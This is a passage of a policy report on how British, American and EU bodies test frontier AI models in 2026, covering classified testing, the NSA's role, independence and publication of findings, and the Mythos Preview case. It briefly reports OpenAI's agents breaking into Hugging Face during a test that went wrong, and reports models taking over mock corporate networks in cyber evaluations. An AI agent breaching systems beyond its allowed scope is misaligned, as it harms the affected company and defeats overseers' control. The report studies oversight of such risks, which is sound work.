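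The member states do not have to fill these gaps. Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets a state withhold information if it considers disclosure "contrary to the essential interests of its security". But a state must do more than invoke this rule. Finland, Germany and several other countries refused to give the Commission information about customs duties on imported military equipment. In 2009 the Court of Justice ruled against them because they had not shown that disclosure would harm their security, and because the officials handling the data had a duty of confidentiality.

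That precedent would help the AI Office only if a state were already legally required to give it the information. Customs law required the reports in the 2009 case, but the AI Act does not require intelligence agencies to tell the office what they know about frontier models, so the office has to rely on states to share it voluntarily.

### AISI's links with the security agencies

The British government involved its security agencies from the start. In September 2023 the advisory board of the taskforce that became AISI included a deputy national security adviser and the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. AISI regularly works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ. When the government renamed AISI in February 2025, it also announced a partnership between AISI and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which does research for the Ministry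 of Defence.

A civilian tester with such partners can ask them which attacks matter and pass its results to people who defend real networks. The partners can also gain access to models through the tester. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the NSA's British counterparts said in April 2026 that they had access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview through AISI. An intelligence agency could therefore examine a model it had not obtained itself, because a civilian institute had a good relationship with the developer.

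This arrangement makes the intelligence agencies partly dependent on AISI's access. In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior official said the government wanted to make sure that US systems were secure before it shared the models with partners, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. British and American intelligence agencies have shared secrets since the 1940s, but AISI's closeness to them did not protect its access in this case.

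### The American taskforce

The US AI Safety Institute started from a weaker position, as part of a standards agency. On 20 November 2024 it announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which brought in experts from the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. Its subjects included nuclear and biological security, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities, MeriTalk reported. Defense One's *NIST sets up new task force on AI and national security* (2024) lists the Pentagon's digital and AI office among the members. Ten national laboratories also joined, according to the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2024), which was one of them.

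The taskforce combined the institute's model testers and developer agreements with other agencies' weapons scientists, hackers and classified information. The institute therefore did not need to employ its own weapons scientists or hackers.

Some tests use secret questions, so the tester has to run the model on computers cleared for classified material. The Energy Department's laboratories were the first to host frontier models in such settings, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide by Horizon, which places technical experts in federal offices. The agreements CAISI announced in May 2026 also allowed for classified testing. At that point the United States had roughly the same arrangement as Britain, in which a civilian body dealt with the companies while security agencies contributed their knowledge.

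### The executive order of June 2026

In May, the spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should test models, according to a Washington Post report cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role in voluntary AI model* (2026). President Trump's executive order of 2 June settled much of the dispute in the security agencies' favour.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) gave three bodies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyberattacks. They were the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian government networks. They also had to set the skill level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

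The same agencies had to design a voluntary programme in which a developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building would qualify. If it would, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and the two can choose those partners together. The order expressly rules out using the programme to create a compulsory licence or approval for new models.

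The 30 days end when the trusted partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. If a company plans to give a model to selected banks on 1 September and to everyone on 1 October, government testers could start on 2 August, 60 days before the public release. The order doesn't clearly cover models that a company never plans to release, which have no release date to count back from. In *After Mythos*, Rosen and Covino noted that CAISI's agreements also seemed to cover only models intended for release, and urged CAISI to negotiate access to internal models too.

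Sharing is voluntary, but Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out that a developer cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment and may not learn the result. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected that the NSA applies the label through a test that companies can neither see nor contest. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office interprets the order as also letting the NSA's director decide when developers may see the assessments.

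The Treasury's prominence is surprising, since it had done little on AI policy before 2026. Horizon explains that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called in the heads of the largest banks on the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, then pushed for faster action on risks to the financial system. Under the order, his department also leads a clearinghouse that works with companies to find software flaws and distribute repairs. The government can send certain test findings there. For example, if a new model can break a common type of banking software, the clearinghouse can help banks repair the software before criminals have a similar model.

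Some of these agencies may lack the capacity for their new duties. The NSA has some of the best cyber specialists in the government, but CISA had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director when Horizon described the order. The Treasury's capacity was hard to judge because the department was so new to the subject.

The agencies finalised the programme by the start of August 2026, and the White House kept it confidential. On 27 August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said "We want access to all the models" but did not say whether any developer had supplied an unreleased one, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). In September Sam Altman said OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review and called the process "productive", as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported.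 Neither companies nor the government has to disclose who takes part, so outsiders cannot tell how many other developers have submitted models.

### What the order leaves to the centre

The order does not name CAISI, and it mentions the Commerce Secretary, acting through the director of NIST, only as someone the lead agencies must consult. Commerce was missing from the list of officials to consult in a May draft, according to BGR (2026), a lobbying firm that compared the draft with the signed order. The draft also allowed the government up to 90 days of access, which some in the industry wanted to cut to 14.

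A national security memorandum from the same month, NSPM-11, does not mention the Commerce Department. It directs the NSA's AI Security Center to form partnerships with willing companies, which could include joint exercises in attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses. It also directs the Energy Department to support new high-security computing facilities and an AI "test range" for national security work. Some officials complained that the order assigned a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

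Legally, though, the order took fairly little away from CAISI. It did not revoke the Commerce Secretary's 2025 statement or the AI Action Plan, and the order's classified benchmark covers only cyber skills. The centre therefore kept its agreements with developers and its other tasks, including work on biological and chemical weapons. DualChem, which FedScoop reported on in October 2026, shows that the chemistry work continued.

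The centre also has an important job testing Chinese open-weight models, which fall outside the voluntary programme. In August the White House told developers that the programme would not cover open-weight models. Its vetting would also concentrate on the top products of American companies, according to a Politico report cited in Semafor's *View*. CAISSI has publicly tested more Chinese open-weight models than any other American agency. The NSA can still run its benchmark on a downloaded model, but its results would probably stay secret.

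Even in cybersecurity, the centre kept some of its role. It continued to evaluate models inside the government after officials told it to stop publishing, and the NSA's AI Security Center works with it on evaluations. It also has the role in the testing programme that CNA reported. Its main loss was the lead on cyber risks, including deciding which models are dangerous enough for special treatment.

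It could lose much more if Congress passed the bill that Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November. MeriTalk reports that the bill would require developers to give the NSA their most powerful models, with information about training and safety tests, for a 30-day review before release. The NSA could extend the review by 30 more days. Its reviews would cover chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as cyberattacks, and companies would generally have to follow its recommendations before releasing a model.

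### Does proper testing require secrets?

The case for placing security testing inside the security agencies, or at least close to them, rests on the premise that the gravest risks depend on classified knowledge. That premise is most convincing for nuclear weapons, because governments keep many details of weapon design secret even though the basic physics has been public for decades.

The premise is weaker for other dangers. Much of the knowledge needed to make a dangerous virus is in published papers, but novices often lack the laboratory skill to use it. The international treaty that bans chemical weapons lists many of the chemicals it controls. In cybersecurity, the general techniques are public, but the most valuable targets and undisclosed flaws are secret. Loss of control over a model, which also worries governments, depends mostly on how the model behaves and very little on state secrets.

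AISI's cyber tests suggest that a body can measure a model's skill without classified knowledge. One test, on a mock corporate network, showed a large advance, and readers don't need state secrets to understand the result. Classified knowledge helps more with interpretation. An ordinary test can show that a model finds flaws in industrial control software, while an intelligence officer may know that a hostile country is looking for that kind of flaw.

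A civilian testing body can sometimes make use of classified knowledge without seeing it. A weapons laboratory could write the questions, run the model in its own secure building, and tell the civilian body only how the model's score compares with earlier models. Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration, as the company described it in August 2025, took a related approach and produced a classifier that separates worrying questions about nuclear technology from harmless ones. The company could use the government's judgement without receiving all the secrets behind it. Such methods are slow, and a score alone does little to help the civilian body understand a surprising result. But they show that a tester needs access to people with clearance more than it needs to be a secret organisation.

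A government with an unclassified tester knows less only if nobody else in the government has the missing knowledge, or if nobody combines that knowledge with the test results. Rosen and Covino make a good case that combining it is the real problem. They see the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the American spy agencies, as the natural place to collect classified threat information, and think CAISI was better placed to learn from industry and outside evaluators about risks. They want the intelligence office to combine the two kinds of information and send usable warnings to the agencies that defend networks.

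The premises therefore support giving evaluation bodies a strong connection to classified work. They are a much weaker case for moving all security testing into an intelligence agency, which might know a great deal about foreign hackers but too little about how developers build and test their models.

### What secrecy costs

Classified results reach fewer people. Officials responsible for hospitals or water plants may have no clearance, and the companies that run them usually have even less access. Moving a test to an intelligence agency can therefore leave a defence department better informed and a health ministry less so. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the move raises the chance of a correct result from 0.6 to 0.9 but lowers the chance that a civilian department receives it from 0.8 to 0.5. The chance that the civilian department receives a correct result falls slightly, from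 0.48 to 0.45. For a defence department whose chance of receiving the result stays at 0.8, it rises from 0.48 to 0.72.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Outside researchers can dispute or repeat a published test, or notice that its questions were too easy. In the Federation of American Scientists article, Liu objects that the NSA both sets the standard for covered frontier models and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch an error. Gottheimer has argued that outside testing organisations lack the security clearances to replace government reviews. His objection applies to many private firms but much less to the federally funded centres Liu wants to involve, such as MITRE and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory, which already work for the Defense Department and have secure facilities.

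A government could publish its rules without publishing its tests. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (De Mooy, 2026) gives the example of encryption. For decades, American export rules told companies which key lengths were controlled, while the government kept its methods of assessing the technology classified. The White House could similarly list the kinds of automated hacking that lead to a review. A precise list might help a company design a model to stay just below the line, but developers already have a fairly good idea of which skills worry governments.

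There is also a reasonable argument for keeping some results private. According to Semafor's opinion piece, the most practical use of the programme is to give the US government a head start, which could help it defend its networks and attack those of its enemies. Publishing a detailed account of a model's best attacks would give that advantage away. This is a much stronger reason to withhold the details of attacks than to withhold the number of models tested or the names of the companies taking part.

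Companies may trust a civilian body more. OpenAI and others argued that model evaluation should stay in a civilian agency, and AI analysts told the Wall Street Journal that companies might worry about security officials delaying their releases. The NSA also wants to use the models it examines, so a developer might reasonably wonder whether the agency is acting as an examiner or a customer. According to New York Times reporting cited by Defense One, the NSA has experimented with Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

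But the evidence that distrust leads companies to withhold models from security agencies is weak. Altman spoke well of the review of Astra. The NSA used Mythos even while Anthropic was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon, the NSA's parent department, over military uses of its models. Companies seem willing to work with a security agency when they want its business or goodwill. They may still be more open with a civilian tester about problems unrelated to defence, such as a model that deceives its users.

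### How France and Germany could fill the EU's gap

Although the AI Office is excluded from classified testing, each EU member state can do its own. France created a national institute for AI evaluation and security, INESIA, in January 2025. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which works for the prime minister, and the economy ministry's directorate for business steer the institute. INESIA is a partnership rather than a new agency, and its members include the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria and the national testing laboratory.

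INESIA therefore has a connection to defence that the AI Office lacks. The General Secretariat prepares the meetings at which the French president and ministers decide defence policy, so a finding could reach them quickly. But INESIA has no power of its own to demand access to a model, and its members have other work.

Germany announced a national body in June 2026. It had little time to recruit specialists before the end of the year, and the AI Office's experience suggests that recruitment may be the hardest part. The German body's value for security work will depend on how closely it cooperates with the country's cybersecurity office, the BSI, and its foreign intelligence service, the BND.

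Both countries may share what they learn with the AI Office. The treaties let a state withhold sensitive information but don't forbid disclosure. National secrecy laws still apply, and intelligence agencies normally need an ally's permission before passing on its secrets. This could be a serious obstacle, because much of the best intelligence about American developers and their models presumably comes from the United States. The recipients in Brussels would also need secure systems and, for most classified material, security clearance from their own countries. The obstacle is practical rather than constitutional, because the Commission already has rules for handling secrets up to the "top secret" level.

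The EU already pools intelligence through its Intelligence and Situation Centre, part of its diplomatic service, which prepares assessments from material that national agencies choose to send. The AI Office could receive regular briefings on how hostile states use frontier models in the same way. But countries with good intelligence tend to share it cautiously when the result goes to 27 governments, and most member states have no team that can test a frontier model. Pooling would therefore rely heavily on a few countries, most likely France and Germany.

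They could help the office without revealing many secrets. Intelligence agencies often write a second version of a report that leaves out the sources and methods. If INESIA suspected that a commercial model could attack a certain type of power station, it could tell the AI Office what kind of skill to look for without saying why. The office could then use Article 92 to test the model and produce its own evidence to defend in court. It would be more delicate for the office to share information with the agencies. The AI Act requires the Commission to protect the trade secrets it obtains, and a developer that expected its answers to reach 27 intelligence agencies would probably tell the office as little as the law allowed.

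## Independence, and who may publish the findings

An evaluation body is fully independent if politicians do not interfere with its conclusions, it does not need the goodwill of the companies it tests, and it can publish its findings without anyone's permission. Few bodies meet all these conditions, and meeting one does not guarantee the others. An intelligence agency with its own legal powers may not need the companies' goodwill, but it publishes very little. A private testing firm can ignore ministers, but the developers who hire it can drop it. CAISI was free to publish assessments until June 2026, but no law protected that freedom, and officials seem to have ended it with a request.

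### The American centre loses two directors

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became head of CAISI in April 2026, but the White House made him resign four days later. Some officials thought the reason was the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times. Several news organisations reported his removal, but the explanation comes from unnamed sources.

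His successor, Chris Fall, had served in the Energy Department during President Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after about three months. The Financial Express (2026) reported that the Commerce Department confirmed his departure without giving a reason. Representative Ro Khanna (2026), a California Democrat, later wrote to the department asking why the White House had "abruptly ousted" both men, but elsewhere in the same letter he wrote that Fall resigned. There is no good public evidence that anyone forced Fall out.

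Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as the centre's acting director while keeping his main job. The centre still had no permanent head in November, according to the Associated Press.

### The halt to public reports

In June, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they implemented the new executive order on testing. Unnamed sources told The Wall Street Journal that one of these officials was Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and that the White House was responsible for the removal of CAISI's May announcement about its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. A White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross's work, but her published statement did not address either instruction.

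The halt was partial. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July, and NIST (2026) released it on 17 July. Six days later, CAISI and AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Associated Press's statement in November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" is therefore too broad, even for the autumn alone, because NIST had by then announced CAISSI guidance on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation.

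The statement is more accurate for model assessments. In late November, the news section of the centre's official page still featured the July report on GLM-5.2. Both July assessments were of Chinese models, so the halt may have applied mainly to American ones, or the administration may have relaxed it for a few weeks. No official has publicly said which explanation is correct.

The Associated Press wrote that "Congress" began asking about the missing reports in August. The best-documented questions came from one member, Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party. His letter of 13 August asked why officials had blocked CAISI's reports, but it was mainly about CAISI's latest assessments of Chinese models, which reportedly no longer included findings on propaganda and censorship. The AI Action Plan had directed the centre to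 publish such findings "as appropriate", which leaves the administration free to withhold them.

Khanna asked for answers by 1 September. It is unclear whether he received any, but the Commerce Department has a poor record of responding. House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026) quotes Zoe Lofgren as complaining that the department had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years. After Democrats won the House in November, Lofgren said she would seek to chair the committee. She also told more than 30 companies, individuals and agencies to preserve their records, according to House Science Committee Democrats.

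### Closer to the White House

On 12 October the technology news site The Information reported a plan to have three senior CAISI officials work at the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. According to CNA, the report did not name the three and cited an unnamed White House official and an unnamed senior Commerce Department official. The Commerce official said that Secretary Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre six months earlier. If so, they had helped run it since about April, when Burns left.

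On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the administration had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who asked for anonymity to protect current staff. The AP did not name the office or say whether this was a looser version of the October plan. The two reports support each other, although neither is backed by a published document. An informal arrangement is harder for Congress to examine because there may be no written order to request.

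The arrangement became less certain within two weeks. On 19 November the administration announced that Cairncross was leaving. *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, another Wall Street Journal report, carried by Hindustan Times, cited an unnamed source as saying that President Trump thought Cairncross lacked the credentials for the job. MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation* reported that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, became acting national cyber director while the nominee, Kirsten Davies, waited for Senate confirmation.

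Some of the centre's senior staff now answer partly to the head of the American intelligence agencies, if the October plan went ahead and still applies. But the White House also plans to reorganise its cybersecurity teams under two security councils, according to EdexLive's *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring*. At the start of December, it was unclear who outside the Commerce Department was supervising the centre.

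### AISI publishes without a right to publish

AISI has no more legal independence than CAISI. It is part of a ministry, and no statute stops a minister from delaying or blocking a report. It does have the general protections of the British civil service. The law requires the government to appoint civil servants on merit, and by convention ministers do not dismiss individual officials. It would therefore be harder for a minister to remove a new director within days, as the White House did.

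AISI's senior staff are unusually close to the centre of government. Jade Leung works both at AISI and as the prime minister's adviser. Transformer reported that in September 2025 AISI appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ as its interim director. These links help findings reach people who can use them, but the same few people may have to both advise the government on its AI policy and decide whether to publish a result that embarrasses it.

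AISI has nevertheless published a good deal, including an assessment of Mythos Preview within a week of the model's announcement. This is decent evidence that close ties to a government do not have to stop a tester from publishing. But a warning about an American company's model does British ministers little harm. AISI's independence would face a harder test if it found a serious flaw in a model the government had just bought for the health service, or in the products of a company whose investment ministers were about to announce. Outsiders do not know how many of AISI's reports stay inside the government, so they cannot tell whether the published ones are typical.

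### The AI Office under trade pressure

The AI Office depends less on the goodwill of companies than the other two bodies do, because it can demand information and fine companies that refuse. Its position in the European Commission gives it much less protection from politics. The EU treaties bar commissioners from taking instructions from any government, including their own. But most commissioners are career politicians, and the AI Office is part of a department that answers to one of them. The AI Act requires the national authorities that enforce it to act independently and impartially, but has no similar rule for the AI Office.

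The Commission also conducts the EU's trade negotiations. If the office's testers recommended that it restrict an American model, it might be negotiating tariffs with Washington at the same time. A commissioner could accept the evidence but delay acting on it because of the talks.

President Trump's threat over the Commission's fine on Google shows that this pressure is real, but not that it works, since the Commission had announced the fine despite months of American criticism. Before the Commission could impose fines under the AI Act, worried researchers and civil society groups wrote to its leaders, urging them to use the new powers "with confidence and resolve", Soares reported. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, said the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years.

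Four months later the Commission had not fined any AI developer under the Act. Fear of American retaliation might be part of the reason, but so might a small staff and the time it takes to build a case. The Commission has published too little about its inquiries for outsiders to judge. Articles 91 and 92 do not require it to publish the answers it receives or the results of its tests. Anyone can ask for the documents under EU transparency law, though the Commission may refuse to protect a company's commercial interests or an ongoing investigation.

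### Ties to the companies

Most people who can test a frontier model learned how at a frontier developer. Burns had worked at Anthropic, and CAISI's Paul Christiano at OpenAI. Staff also leave evaluation bodies for developers, often for much higher pay. A tester may go easy on a former employer out of loyalty, or on any large developer in the hope of a job.

Rules can deal with part of this problem. American criminal law bars federal employees from working on matters that affect their own financial interests, so a tester who still owned shares in a developer would normally have to sell them or let colleagues test its models. Friendships and career plans are much harder to regulate. A ban on hiring from developers would remove many of these conflicts, but it would leave the bodies with few people able to do the work.

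Burns's removal suggests that ties to companies can also be a political problem. If officials judge testers by the reputation of a former employer, researchers from an unpopular company have a good reason not to apply, and the centre loses their knowledge of how that company builds its models.

The centre's own goals can conflict too. In March 2026, NIST listed five areas of focus for CAISI, including supporting the adoption of AI throughout the American economy and shaping international conditions in favour of American AI (NIST, 2026). Reporting a serious flaw in a leading American model would make both harder. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict, because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress split the two roles in 1974. CAISI does not regulate anyone, so its conflict is milder, but it still has a reason to prefer favourable findings about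 American products. The British ministry and the European Commission also promote AI.

The most direct way a company could put pressure on a tester would be to reduce its access after an unwelcome report. No such case has been documented at any of the three bodies. Anthropic did not explain why it withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI, but AISI's published results on the earlier Mythos had mostly supported Anthropic's claims about it. The absence of known cases is weak reassurance, because a tester who fears losing access can avoid a confrontation by softening a sentence or leaving out a result, and nobody outside would notice.

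Companies publicly credit AISI with finding flaws in their safeguards, which suggests that they tolerate a fair amount of criticism, though these are usually flaws they have fixed. Independence matters more when the tester finds a problem that the company cannot fix before a planned launch.

OpenAI's support for the American centre, CAISI, also complicates the centre's independence. The company publicly called for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities, and discussed preserving its power with administration officials, according to the Wall Street Journal's sources. OpenAI may value skilled testers. It may also prefer a civilian centre, which cannot delay a release, over a security agency, which might try to. In either case, CAISI needs the companies' praise to win money from Congress, which gives it another reason to stay on good terms with them.

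### Does closeness to power help?

Supporters of the new reporting line think it will make the centre more influential. The White House official quoted by The Information said that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI. The coordination problem was real. CAISI apparently tested Anthropic's model days before the government restricted it in June, and Fall was reportedly briefed on what the model could do, yet the tests seem to have had little effect on the decision. Being closer to the White House might also bring the centre more money. Kratsios, one of the proposed supervisors, had told Congress in July that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop reported.

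Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter findings or play them down to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to do this work. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, thought that giving Clayton and the Pentagon's technology chief leading roles made model safety a matter of national security and executive discretion, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

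No public evidence shows that anyone has changed the centre's findings. There is better evidence that findings have been withheld, because the June halt kept some from being published, if the Wall Street Journal's sources are right. Cairncross reportedly delivered the request and was later supposed to supervise some of the staff whose reports he had stopped.

The evidence for the benefits of closeness to government is thinner. If the account given to The Information is correct, two White House officials had been helping to run the centre for six months by October. During that time it lost two directors and published less, and its budget stayed at $10 million. Closeness brought no obvious quick benefits, though this is not a fair test because Congress sets the budget and some of the centre's influence may not have been visible.

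Influence and control can exist separately, although both sides also tend to treat them as inseparable. A president's advisers can receive every test result, and call the testers in to explain it, without having the power to dismiss the director or block a report. AISI's links to the prime minister's office work roughly this way, although only by custom.

### What secrecy protects and what it costs

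The administration had a reasonable security argument for stopping the reports. Information about a new model's skill at attacking software can help attackers, and a few weeks of secrecy may let the government repair its own systems first. The argument is strongest for withholding the attacks themselves and flaws that nobody has fixed, and weaker for withholding scores.

The joint report on Kimi K3 shows how much testers can safely reveal. CAISI (2026) reported that Kimi K3 took over a mock corporate network in one of ten attempts. On average it reached step 17 of 32, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. In a separate test with 41 tasks based on real browser flaws, it never ran its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the strongest models did so on 20 tasks on average. These results are of little use to an attacker, but they let a company with a small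 and badly defended network know that a model anyone will soon be able to download might be able to break into it.

CAISI and AISI published their report on 23 July, and Moonshot planned to release the model's weights by 27 July, so governments with no testers of their own had up to four days' warning for free. If the report had been classified, most of those governments would have had to rely on the company's claims or wait for someone else to test the model.

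Other researchers can also check published work. The report stated that its estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber skill was less certain than usual because it came from a single benchmark. That benchmark is public, so a university could repeat the test. If the work were classified, only a few people could notice that the estimate was uncertain, and some of them might have a stake in the result.

Selective publication can mislead the public more than publishing nothing, even when every published report is accurate. Suppose a body tests ten models and finds serious dangers in three. If officials let it publish all seven reassuring reports but only one of the three alarming ones, the public sees one dangerous model in eight, or 12.5%, when the true share is 30%.

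When official reports stop, people have to rely more on what developers choose to disclose. Ten House members from both parties wrote in September that the country could not rely on companies' "self-selected public reporting of incidents of concern", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. Their objection applies equally to a government that publishes only some of its test results.

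### How a body could have both influence and candour

A law could require each body to publish a short summary of every evaluation within a fixed period. The summary would name the model, the dangers tested and the main result, and the details of attacks would go into a classified annex. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reported that five Democratic senators asked for a reply in this form in August, when they questioned the administration about its limits on access to advanced models. A period of about 90 days would leave time for fixes, and security researchers often give software makers that long to repair a flaw before they publish it. Officials could still remove sensitive details but could not hide that a test had taken place.

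A fixed term for the director, with dismissal only for stated reasons such as misconduct, would make it harder to repeat what happened to Burns. In the United States, this protection would probably be weaker than it appears on paper. In 2025 Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission even though the law limited the grounds for removing them.

Britain already has a law protecting the independence of an official body that works closely with ministers. The Office for Budget Responsibility produces the forecasts that the finance minister uses for the budget. Its statute gives it complete discretion over how it does its work and requires it to publish its reports. The minister needs the consent of a parliamentary committee to appoint or dismiss its chair. A similar law for AISI could allow for a classified annex, since testing AI models for dangerous weapons capabilities involves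 more secrets than forecasting.

Regular reports to the legislature would help too, if the testers wrote them. The House bill on the American centre would require an annual report on new capabilities, but the Commerce Secretary would write it and could leave out an awkward finding. Lofgren's unanswered letters show that a legislature must also be willing to enforce its requests.

No law in the EU, UK or US gives the head of the AI evaluation body a fixed term or requires the body to publish test results. The EU comes closest to a duty to report. Under Article 112 of the AI Act, the Commission must tell the European Parliament and the member states by August 2028 whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources, but it need not describe any model. The EU's scientific panel can also send the office a warning without the Commission's approval, though nothing guarantees that the warning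 will be made public. Britain has the best record of publishing, but no law protects that practice. In the United States, legal protections have only been proposed.

Joint testing might offer some protection without a new law. When two governments test a model together, each has its own copy of the results, so one may be able to publish if the other refuses. The Kimi K3 report appeared during the American halt, perhaps partly because AISI was a joint author. But CAISI also published its GLM-5.2 assessment that month without a partner, so the fact that both models were Chinese may have mattered more. For an unreleased American model, the developer's agreement with each tester might still forbid publication.

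## What each government knew in 2026: the Mythos and Hugging Face cases

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking skills, and chose which governments could test it. This case mostly shows how early each evaluation body could measure a new capability and whether its government used the result. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test that went wrong. That case shows whether governments hear about an accident inside a company.

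### London tests Mythos Preview

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes the institute's first work on Mythos Preview as pre-deployment testing, so AISI presumably had the model before 7 April, when Anthropic announced it and gave it to selected companies. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the tests on 10 April and said AISI had already acted on its findings. It is unclear what AISI did. The institute published its results on 13 April.

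Mythos Preview took over the 32-step mock corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI estimates that the exercise would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview failed on "Cooling Tower", a mock network that includes industrial equipment, but AISI warned against drawing strong conclusions from this because the model got stuck in the part of the network made up of ordinary office computers.

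AISI advised organisations to install security updates, control who has access to their systems and keep good logs, and directed them to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) for help. The NCSC had already published a warning on 30 March. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, report that the best public models could by then complete more than half of a simulated attack on a company, for about £65 per full attempt. British officials were therefore already monitoring a trend when Mythos Preview arrived, and the new result made the NCSC's warning more urgent.

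AISI's April figures probably understated the danger. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview existed in two versions, an early internal one and a much stronger one that Anthropic gave to its partners. AISI seems to have tested the early version first. The newer version, covered in its May report, took over the corporate network twice as often. For about a month, AISI's published results apparently described a weaker model than the one that some 50 companies and other organisations already had. Early access can leave testers with an outdated picture unless the developer also gives them the final version.

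In May AISI also reported how fast models were improving. It measures the length of cyber task that a model can complete with 80% reliability, counted in the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it had estimated that this length doubled every 8 months, and by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. If the length doubles every d months, one year multiplies it by

annual growth = 2^(12/d)

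If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 8 months, as estimated in November, it grows to about 2.8 times its starting level in a year. If it doubles every 4.7 months, as estimated in February, it grows to about 5.9 times that level. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both exceeded even the faster trend. A minister who planned next year's cyber defences using the November estimate would have prepared for less than half the growth implied by the February estimate.

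The trend is uncertain, though. Only six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the tests can no longer measure the best models properly.

### Washington restricts Mythos and Fable

The US government heard about Mythos Preview from Anthropic. The company said when it announced the model that it was in ongoing discussions with American officials, according to Antena 3's *Mythos, AI-ul capabil de atacuri cibernetice la scară largă, rămâne inaccesibil*. ICT Business' *Anthropic and EC Discuss AI Models* reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve head Jerome Powell briefed Wall Street executives that month, and that the Treasury was among the agencies seeking access to the model. There is little public evidence of what CAISI knew in April, when the White House removed its new director.

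In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski note that government users in allied countries lost access without warning. The French AI and Digital Council dates the suspension to 12 June and describes it as the moment an often-discussed "kill switch" became real. Fable 5 stayed offline for 18 days, according to Tom's Hardware, and returned with one additional narrow filter.

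CAISI was well placed to inform this decision, since it belongs to the department that issued the order and had apparently tested the model only days earlier. Yet Transformer, citing Politico, lists seven officials who took part in the first White House discussions, and none worked at CAISI. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday. Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic to restore access.

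The Commerce Secretary was one of the seven, so CAISI's results may have reached the discussion through him. But the results seem to have had little influence, because the restriction sorted users by nationality, and a technical finding about hacking skill would not by itself lead anyone to do that. The filter that Anthropic added before Fable 5 returned looks much more like a fix that testers would usually recommend.

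The administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer describes CAISI as only peripherally involved in that decision too. It is unclear what evidence changed officials' minds. OpenAI's documentation credits AISI, but not CAISI, with finding vulnerabilities in the model, although the American government influenced when OpenAI could release it.

### Brussels waits five months

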